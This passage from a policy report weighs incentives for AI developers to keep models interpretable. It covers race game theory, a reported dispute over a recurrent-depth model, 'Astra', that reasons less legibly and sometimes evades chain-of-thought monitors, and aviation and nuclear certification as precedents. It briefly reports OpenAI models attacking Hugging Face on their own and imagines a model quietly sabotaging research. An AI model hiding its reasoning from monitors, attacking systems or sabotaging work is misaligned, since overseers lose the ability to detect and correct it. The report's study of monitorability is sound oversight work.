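- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Yet deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). If S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 8, the first threshold is 10, and the second is 35 when D is 100 and 260 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, which widens as the catastrophe gets worse, each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off.

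A state races even faster if it thinks its system is safer than its rival's, because it expects that going first will also reduce the chance of catastrophe. This "saviour premium" increases with D. The same reasoning could lead a careful company to abandon an interpretable design. If it believes that even its opaque system would be safer than a rival's, fear of disaster gives it a reason to stop sacrificing capability.

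Tan's result depends on the assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. The worked game can include this assumption by setting the risk of disaster at 30% whenever either design is opaque. Against an opaque rival, a state then faces the same risk whichever design it chooses, so D cancels out and going opaque is always the best reply, as Tan finds. Against an interpretable rival, however, going opaque yields 63 − 0.3D and restraint yields 47.5 − 0.05D, so restraint is better for any D above 62. A shared catastrophe can therefore remove a state's reason to show restraint alone but still leave it a strong reason to do so if its rival does too.

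The model by Abraham and colleagues has the same structure. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still has a chance x of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If that product is smaller than c, joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since Abraham and colleagues model countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan models states already in one.

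Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a game in which two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable, but existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing is in no country's interest. They start from a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They then lower the value of a joint race to 1, because a race raises several risks, including loss of control, misuse and preventive war. Rushing also leaves less time for safety research, and tests that reveal a danger are of little use to a country that feels unable to stop. An interpretable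 design has the same limitation, because seeing a problem helps only if the developer is able to act on it. Finally, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival also holds back.

Only the order of these numbers matters, and the last step produces a tie between racing alone and joint restraint, so a slightly more optimistic view of winning would restore the dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They disagree with Tan mainly about whether a country ever has to treat its rival's racing as certain. They think racing provokes the rival to race, and they saw no true race in 2025, when governments were investing fairly little, researchers still moved between countries and companies released many models openly. That evidence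 is more than a year old, and the argument becomes weaker as governments get more involved.

The LessWrong post calculates how likely a disaster must be before joint restraint becomes stable. If neither side builds superintelligent AI, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses L if it doesn't, so building alone has a negative expected payoff once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + L). This threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal. The harm of losing to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust an agreement needs. A commenter objects that a leader might value victory enormously, for example because it could bring a cure for ageing, which would raise the threshold.

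The post also answers Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. On the view of AI that Ash criticises, building the system amounts to using it, so a country that held back could not retaliate. The post replies that when joint restraint is stable, neither side needs the threat of retaliation, only assurance that the other is complying. That is right within the model, but it depends almost entirely on verification.

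An agreement to use interpretable designs should be easier to keep than the pause these authors discuss. Countries that pause give up the whole prize for as long as the pause lasts, while developers who all adopt interpretable designs still get useful systems and share the profits. They therefore have less incentive to defect, provided these designs are only modestly less capable.

Tan proposes two ways to reduce it further. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, with a penalty of 2D in the two-player game. Tan concedes that nobody could collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe but thinks the threat would still deter developers beforehand. That seems optimistic, since everyone would know the penalty couldn't be collected. The other proposal is to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the second state about 42% of the value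 would close the suicide region, and with D at 1,000 it would take 49%. A smaller capability gap has much the same effect as a prize-sharing contract, because the careful developer then earns a larger share by itself. The developer also doesn't have to trust the winner to pay.

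## OpenAI's Astra: a dispute over a more efficient but less legible design

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reported design goes against a norm that some of OpenAI's own researchers had helped write. The norm was that developers should keep their models' reasoning in readable text. Readable reasoning requires a much smaller sacrifice than an interpretable design, but it is also a much weaker property, because a model that writes out its reasoning is still an opaque network. If competition can weaken even this norm, an informal understanding is unlikely to persuade developers to make the larger sacrifice for interpretable designs.

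### A request that bound nobody

The norm's main text is the July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well people or other models can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. They also asked developers to consider the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, and to publish them in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models).

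Only the last request could lead a developer to give up much, and it was the most loosely worded. A developer with a new architecture that lacked readable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed", and should document the decision if it deployed the model. The paper set no threshold, and its authors signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. They were also wary of firm commitments because a strict rule would prevent developers from training a model's reasoning directly, which might make the model safer even if it made the text a less faithful record.

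The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, came closer to a rule in January 2026. In an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, it recommended architectures that have to write out long chains of reasoning, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It gave the example of a developer turning down a slight gain in capability because the change would make the reasoning much less legible. But the recommendation began with "all else equal", a condition that rarely holds between competitors, and the Forum said that other considerations could override it.

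Developers did act on the easier requests. In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, one of the position paper's lead authors welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started to discuss the subject in system cards. According to Particle News' *OpenAI publishes framework showing chain-of-thought monitoring bests output-only oversight*, OpenAI's researchers called the sacrifice a "monitorability tax", which a developer can accept by running a smaller model with longer written reasoning and using more compute on each answer.

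### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer passes each token through every layer once, writes the next token and starts again. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the model sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) gives the general form. If h₀ is the list of numbers for the input and f is the block, then

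h₁ = f(h₀), h₂ = f(h₁), and so on up to h_R,

where R is the number of loops. Only h_R goes to the output stage. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a network of four layers in which the second and third run three times, so the data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The network does eight layers of processing with the weights of four, and nobody can read the intermediate results.

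The loops leave the chain of thought in place. Sebastian Raschka, an independent researcher, points out that they add hidden computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would. A model that can compute more between tokens may need to write fewer of them.

The technique was public long before Astra. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues argued that it needs less memory than written reasoning and no specially prepared training examples. They also hoped it would capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as physical intuition. In October 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* described a model that adjusts how many loops it runs for each token.

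### How much the loops save

Kahn's reported saving of 50% to 90%, a G of 2 to 10, comes from unnamed studies, and the research literature suggests a smaller advantage. Some of the most striking results are savings in parameters, not compute. For example, *Looped World Models* (2026) cites work in which looped transformers matched standard ones on one kind of task with less than 10% of the parameters. Reusing parameters saves memory, but the chip must still repeat the arithmetic. In a standard looped model, running time and attention memory both grow in proportion to the number of loops.

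*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) acknowledges that, without its proposed training recipe, a larger ordinary model can beat a looped one trained with the same compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* read the paper as showing a speed gain of about 30%, all of it from better use of memory. That would make G about 1.3. At the central growth rate for effective compute, a developer that refused to use loops would then fall three or four weeks behind, compared with two to seven months on Kahn's figures.

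Neither estimate describes Astra itself. The smaller one would be more discouraging for coordination, because a leading developer would have strained the norm for less than a month's advantage. But there was another commercial reason to do so, since Kahn notes that hidden reasoning makes it harder to distil a model (to train a cheaper model on its outputs). A developer that keeps its model's reasoning in text may give up some protection against copying as well as some compute.

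### The leak and OpenAI's replies

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that if the story was accurate, the company appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

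Adler's charge went further than the position paper and the Forum's brief, neither of which prohibited any architecture. Some researchers held a stricter view. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes them as treating any step that weakens monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon". But nobody had turned that view into a rule, so critics and OpenAI could disagree about whether any limit existed.

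Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the position paper's authors, replied within a day. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. He and colleagues said the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI nevertheless disputed The Information's reporting and said it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often than earlier models.

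When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall, and it extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. By measuring monitorability and publishing an unfavourable result, OpenAI did most of what the position paper recommended. It deployed the model despite that result, which the paper allowed.

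Pachocki also said that monitorability was declining for reasons unrelated to architecture. He gave some of them in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), which also argued for slowing development when safety requires it. According to the Taiwanese news site udn, he wrote that models increasingly control their own reasoning and that their interactions with people, tools and other AI systems are becoming more complex.

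In November, Pachocki and 14 co-authors published evidence that only partly supports him. Their study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that models reason better without writing when their pretraining loss is lower, but also after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and further training on text written by other models can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect monitorability to fall as models become more capable. Ward, Gould and colleagues also warn, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that monitoring could become much less effective within a few years even without a new architecture.

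A ban on loops would therefore slow the decline in readability but not stop it. An informal norm is also hard to enforce because the decline has more than one cause, so a developer whose model becomes less readable can usually blame something other than the design.

### Whether total depth is the right measure

Pachocki's defence rests on the idea that the amount of reasoning a model can hide depends on the total processing between written tokens, however the developer achieves it. A block of 32 layers that runs twice allows about as much hidden reasoning as 64 layers that run once. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing, a model with a depth of 100 has to write down intermediate results about ten times, whether or not some of those layers are repeats. Developers had been adding ordinary layers for years, and few people had objected.

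Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has turned this idea into something an evaluator could calculate. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, it builds on work by Google DeepMind researchers and measures the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, this is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17),

where w is the number of values the model carries for each token and n is the length of the text in tokens. With 100 layers, w = 8,192 and n = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. If every layer ran twice, it would be 17,200. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

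A factor of two is not obviously small on this measure. Redwood Research equates it with years of normal growth. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, models with 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long without writing anything. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six. The researchers have little confidence in the exact number, and a repeated layer probably adds less than a new one.

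Astra seems unusually good at reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist and a coauthor of the position paper, wrote after the release that the model appeared to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", as Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported. The LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which Astra, without writing out any reasoning, handled tasks about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The post concludes that depth is a poor proxy for hidden reasoning. Alternatively, depth may be a decent proxy and doubling it may have a large effect. Pachocki's figure is not very reassuring in either case. However, an informal estimate by the researcher Joey Yudelson suggests that a model would need six to eight times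 as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in one test environment.

Greenblatt's main objection is that Pachocki's statement would be true even if OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later. A developer can't deepen a trained ordinary network without adding layers, but Geiping and colleagues' model, trained with an average of 32 loops, could make use of 64 afterwards. A developer could train a model with few loops and add more when a rival pulled ahead, so an inspector would have to check the number of loops in use as well as the design.

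So far there is little sign that researchers want very high loop counts. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written literature summary in which loop counts fell as models grew, from 32 in Geiping and colleagues' model to four in a 2025 model and two in the larger *Loop the Loopies!* model. Every extra loop uses compute that could have gone to more written reasoning, and transformers learn much of their reasoning from human text. These are good reasons to doubt that a race to hundreds of loops has begun, but the models in the summary were far smaller than Astra.

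### Copying, a common standard and the EU reporting duty

Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than that rivals would copy the technique and extend it until no readable reasoning was left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed the position paper, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. If developers are in an assurance game, such a standard could help by letting each see that the others are holding back.

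Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, published as a draft on 10 September 2026, would require companies to report the approximate opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They might not need to see the designs if they could interview employees and staff could report false statements to them. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. These disclosures would expose few trade secrets, and a company can calculate depth before training starts. But the proposal would not limit how much opaque serial depth a model could have.

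Pachocki told reporters in September that OpenAI was talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards". Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the position paper. Korbak and Balesni had backed Pachocki's statement about depth a month earlier. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that, by Balesni's account, the three had been pressing inside OpenAI for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring. Korbak believed he lost his job for raising such concerns. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns. The accounts contradict each other, but either way OpenAI lost three people who had been working towards a common standard.

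By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the leading companies had adopted a common standard. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's main rivals had copied the technique, because they keep their architectures secret. The Turkish news site Mynet, relaying TechCrunch's summary of a report by The Information, said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed it, which does not show that either had deployed it. Some developers of open models use loops, but *Loop the Loopies!* appeared before the leak, so it is not an example of copying Astra.

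The European Union has gone somewhat further than the industry. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that the report covers the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any external evaluators' findings, along with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples would reveal little about reasoning that a model never writes down. A company could also still deploy a less readable model once it had reported on it. The report goes to a regulator, not to the rivals who would need to know that the company was holding back.

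## Aviation certification: giving up performance for software that can be analysed

OpenAI could release Astra despite unfavourable results in its own tests because no outside body had to approve the model first. Aviation regulators, by contrast, are gatekeepers, bodies that must approve a product before anyone may sell or use it. To certify an airliner, they expect people to be able to analyse the software on board.

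The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Both accept DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval.

### From the severity of a failure to the evidence required

Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. That assessment sets the software's assurance level, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce.

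| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
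| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Regulators want any catastrophic failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate that by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore relies on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the code, instead of assigning a probability to software failure. They can produce that evidence only if they can understand the code.

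Much of that evidence concerns traceability. At levels A to C, each requirement for the system must be linked to more detailed requirements, and each of those to specific lines of code and tests. The code and tests must also trace back to requirements, and if a reviewer finds a line of code that no requirement explains, the manufacturer must remove or justify it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes conventional design as "done by humans for humans". Software of this kind meets the definition of an interpretable design, although no single engineer follows all of the code in a large aircraft.

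Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The strictest criterion, for level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same. For example, an invented rule might deploy the spoilers, the panels on a wing that destroy lift after landing, if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. Four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC for this rule.

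| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

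The weaker criterion for level B can miss mistakes that MC/DC catches. Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the rule has "or", so that the spoilers need both weight on the wheels and spinning wheels to deploy. A tester could try a normal landing, with all three conditions true, and then the same landing with the spoilers unarmed. These tests cover both outcomes, and the faulty program passes them. MC/DC also requires a test with only one of the two wheel signals, in which the spoilers stay down when they should deploy.

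A neural network could easily pass such a test, but the result would mean very little. Its code is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions with few decisions, so a handful of inputs exercises nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the criterion doesn't cover. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, identifies a problem that arises earlier, in traceability. A designer can't derive requirements that describe thousands of individual weights, or show that those weights together satisfy the higher-level requirement.

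### Multicore processors

The need to analyse software can reduce its performance even when people wrote every line of it. The cores of a multicore processor can each run their own program, but they usually share memory and the connections to it. When two cores request data at the same moment, one has to wait.

Waiting matters because flight software has deadlines. Engineers need to know a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds when it runs alone, spends 4 of them on memory and has to finish within 20. If its core takes turns with three others at the same memory, every request may have to wait for three others. The memory part could then take 16 milliseconds, and the whole program would take 22 and miss its deadline. In ordinary tests the program might almost always finish in 12, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.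 Real chips are harder to analyse than this example because manufacturers often treat the way their chips settle competing requests as a trade secret.

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193, 2024) sets objectives for multi-core chips that run software at levels A to C. For levels A and B, the manufacturer must find every channel through which one program could delay or disturb another and verify that its countermeasures work. It must also show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply, and have a way to detect and contain failures inside the chip. This can include a "safety net", a separate mechanism designed on the assumption that part of the system will misbehave, which limits the consequences.

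Testing everything together is expensive. The circular lets the manufacturer avoid much of it by testing each program separately, if it proves that no program can exceed its share of time or memory, whatever the other cores are doing. At level C, the manufacturer may skip the search for interference channels if the programs don't need that separation for safety, but it then has to test them together. The circular doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once, because the FAA believes neither the industry nor the regulators know enough about it. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) contains nearly the same objectives. A manufacturer may use another method if it provides an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it.

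These objectives apply only when at least two cores are active. A manufacturer can avoid them by switching off all but one core of a multicore chip, which was a common choice in avionics during the 2010s. Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reported that EASA's earlier conditions for individual projects had the same threshold. Suppliers seldom advertise which products fly with idle cores, so the total sacrifice is hard to estimate.

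A manufacturer that switches off three of a chip's four cores gives up 75% of its nominal computing power. The loss of usable power is smaller, because only work that is sure to finish on time counts towards certification. In the example, four cores are guaranteed to finish four programs every 22 milliseconds, while one core is guaranteed to finish one every 10 milliseconds. Using all four cores would provide only about 1.8 times as much guaranteed work as using one.

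Aviation Today's *Interference Poses Biggest Challenge to Using Multicore Processors in Avionics* describes how the chip industry moved away from single-core processors in search of more performance. Avionics is too small a market to reverse that shift, so avionics companies have had to accept it. Weight-sparse transformers are in a similar position, because they have to run on chips that suit dense models.

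Regulators took about ten years to settle the rules for multicore chips. According to the encyclopedia entry *CAST-32A*, their international software team, CAST, published a position paper in 2014 and revised it in 2016. EASA issued formal guidance in January 2022, and the FAA did so in January 2024. The revised paper had no official force, but authorities in the Americas, Europe and Asia had coordinated it, so they shared a list of concerns years before any of them had a formal rule. They became less cautious about multicore chips as they learned how to analyse the chips.

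### Machine learning

The sacrifice is greater with machine learning, which still has no standard route to approval for the most critical functions. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A fixed model can go through safety assurance as part of the aircraft's design, but each update has to go through it again. Systems that learn in flight remain a research topic and may need new regulations. The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, and meanwhile sets conditions project by project.

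In the second issue of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only in components below level B, and unsupervised learning (training on data without labels) only at level D. It said this was because there was little experience with the proposed methods and no accepted way yet to comply with some of the hardest objectives. The paper is non-binding guidance.

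SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a common standard, ARP6983/ED-324, with a similar limit. The draft they presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, up to level C. The joint committee was formed in 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

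EASA has also begun to write formal rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, on the trustworthiness of AI in general, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described both the November text and the third issue as proposals.

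Research is about as far along as the rules. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have made machine learning compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs. It also cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level.

These documents mainly limit how much harm an opaque model could do, without banning such models outright, and they let manufacturers compensate for what they can't explain. For example, a neural network could suggest a landing path while a conventional program, which engineers can analyse, rejects any suggestion outside safe limits. This approach may be a more useful precedent for AI policy than a rule about designs, because it requires readability only where a failure would be serious.

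The limits also seem to influence what developers build. EASA observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. This is some of the best evidence that a gatekeeper can shift developers towards more readable designs without prescribing one. But EASA doesn't assume these systems are safe. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue, explains that knowledge-based systems would need their own form of assurance, because a reasoning engine draws conclusions that nobody wrote down.

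According to the same post, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step if an AI system made flying safer overall, though never for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. That would answer the reasonable complaint that strict gatekeepers count the accidents a new system might cause and ignore those it might prevent.

### What certification costs

Public data on the cost are poor. Industry estimates of the extra cost of developing software under DO-178C range from about 25% to 150%, depending on the assurance level and the company's experience, and many come from consultants who sell help with certification. The FAA has said that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, but that period covers the whole aircraft and overlaps with its development.

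The highest of these estimates multiplies the cost by only 2.5, and switching off cores cuts a four-core chip's performance by a factor of 4 at most. These ratios are comparable to a G between 1 and 10, the range that fits the evidence on Steerling-8B, and far below the 100 to 1,000 of weight-sparse transformers. Aviation therefore provides no evidence that a gatekeeper could hold companies to a sacrifice that large. Keeping machine learning out of levels A and B may be a bigger sacrifice, but nobody can estimate the value of products that manufacturers haven't built.

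### Why manufacturers accept it

A manufacturer could save money by skipping certification, but airlines couldn't legally use its aircraft. Airbus and Boeing also face the same requirements. Each needs approval from the FAA and EASA to sell in both the US and Europe, so neither can undercut the other with software that nobody has analysed.

The invented game between two AI developers shows how much difference this makes. Leaving aside any loss from a disaster, a developer whose rival chooses an interpretable design expects 72 points if it goes opaque and 47.5 if it chooses an interpretable design too. If a gatekeeper sometimes detects the opaque design and keeps it off the market, leaving its developer with nothing, going opaque scores better on average only if the chance of getting through is above 47.5/72, or 66%. A gatekeeper that caught slightly more than a third of violations would therefore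 deter even a developer with no fear of disaster, as long as its rival complied.

Mutual recognition extends the arrangement across borders. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet common minimum standards. An agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, lets each regulator rely on much of the other's work, so a manufacturer can use largely the same evidence in both markets, which makes compliance cheaper. A country that tried to attract manufacturers with lax rules would gain little, because other countries could refuse its certificates.

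Finally, crashes are public. Investigators recover the flight recorders and usually publish what they find, and passengers may avoid that type of aircraft or stop flying for a while. Each manufacturer therefore has some interest in its rivals' safety.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, agreed to buy A320neos. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which was quicker.

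The engines were larger and sat further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The MCAS code was understandable and did what its requirements specified. The fault was in the requirements and in the judgement of severity. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing also greatly increased MCAS's power over the tail during development. Traceability and coverage tests can't detect mistakes like these because they only check the code against its requirements.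 An interpretable AI system could fail in the same way if its developer misjudged what it should do or how dangerous a failure would be.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to authorised Boeing employees. A US House committee concluded in September 2020 that those employees faced conflicts of interest, that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to these problems. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave it a strong reason to play down anything new. Although Boeing could not skip certification, it could still gain a competitive advantage by making certification easier.

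Having several regulators helped limit the damage. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, and EASA did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

Regulators would be even more tempted to delegate with AI, since the developers employ most of the people who understand the newest systems. The FAA admits in its roadmap that its conventional experience isn't enough for AI, and it has had to hire specialists.

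### Military aircraft

Civil certification doesn't bind armed forces, which approve their own aircraft. The testing company Rapita Systems lists separate military airworthiness guidance, including the American handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, alongside the civil rules on multicore chips. Military standards can be strict, but the body that approves a military aircraft belongs to the same government that wants to use it against rivals.

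In 2023 the US Air Force let machine-learning programs fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. But no civil regulator had a standard route for approving a learned system with that much control over an airliner. Neither the US Air Force nor a rival air force needs the FAA's approval, and checking what hostile states are doing is a different problem from certifying a willing applicant's product.

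### Which of these conditions hold for AI

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of the aviation certificate, since the EU's code of practice requires a report but not approval. Requiring approval only for sales would also leave companies' internal use of their models uncontrolled. An aircraft manufacturer earns almost nothing from an aircraft it can't sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write its code and help build its next model.

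A government could impose one rule on every company selling in its market, as the FAA does. Extending the rule abroad would be harder, because people can download open-weight models from anywhere and AI has no counterpart to the Chicago Convention. A similar international system could grow from informal papers like the one on multicore chips, but aviation's has had eighty years to develop.

Only some AI failures are visible. The attack on Hugging Face was obvious, but a model that subtly weakened the research it was helping with might leave no sign. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from accidents that killed hundreds of people at a time, but nobody could learn that way from a catastrophe that ended human control.

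The hardest condition to reproduce may be having something definite to check. Software for spoilers has a short list of requirements, and a reviewer can trace every line of code to one of them. A chatbot has no such list, and researchers haven't agreed on a measure of interpretability that could take the place of MC/DC. EASA's proposed third issue, as quoted in the blog post, places artificial general intelligence outside "what can presently be certified". Keeping pace would also be difficult, since leading companies release new models several times a year and the joint committee has spent seven years on its first machine-learning standard.

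These objections are much weaker for narrow uses. A regulator can specify what a system for reading X-rays or scoring loan applications must do, require approval before use, and demand more interpretable designs where mistakes would do more harm. On the structured data used for credit scoring, the capability sacrifice may also be small enough for companies to accept.

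## Nuclear safety limits: giving up output while uncertainty remains

Nuclear regulators approve reactors before use, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft, but they also limit the power at which an approved reactor may run. They can lower the limit when new evidence casts doubt on the calculations behind it, and raise it once the doubt is resolved. In 1973 American regulators tightened the limits on ten working reactors because the fuel did not behave as the models had assumed. Since then they have approved power increases across the industry that total far more than those reactors lost.

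### Limits on heat

The fuel in most reactors is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. The cladding is one of several barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping.

The U.S. regulation *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) defines a safety limit as a bound on an important variable, such as pressure, that protects the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. Automatic equipment must act before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. If the reactor does exceed one, the operator must shut it down, investigate the cause and wait for the regulator's permission to restart. The operator must also keep the plant in the condition that the accident analysis assumes, including a cap on the heat produced by each foot of fuel.

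That cap comes mainly from analyzing a hypothetical accident in which a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops almost at once, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces 6 or 7% of full power at first. In a reactor rated at 1,930 megawatts of heat, that is more than 100 megawatts. Emergency pumps have to refill the core before the cladding gets too hot. Fuel that was running at higher power is hotter when the pipe breaks and produces more decay heat afterwards, so limiting the temperature in this accident also limits everyday power.

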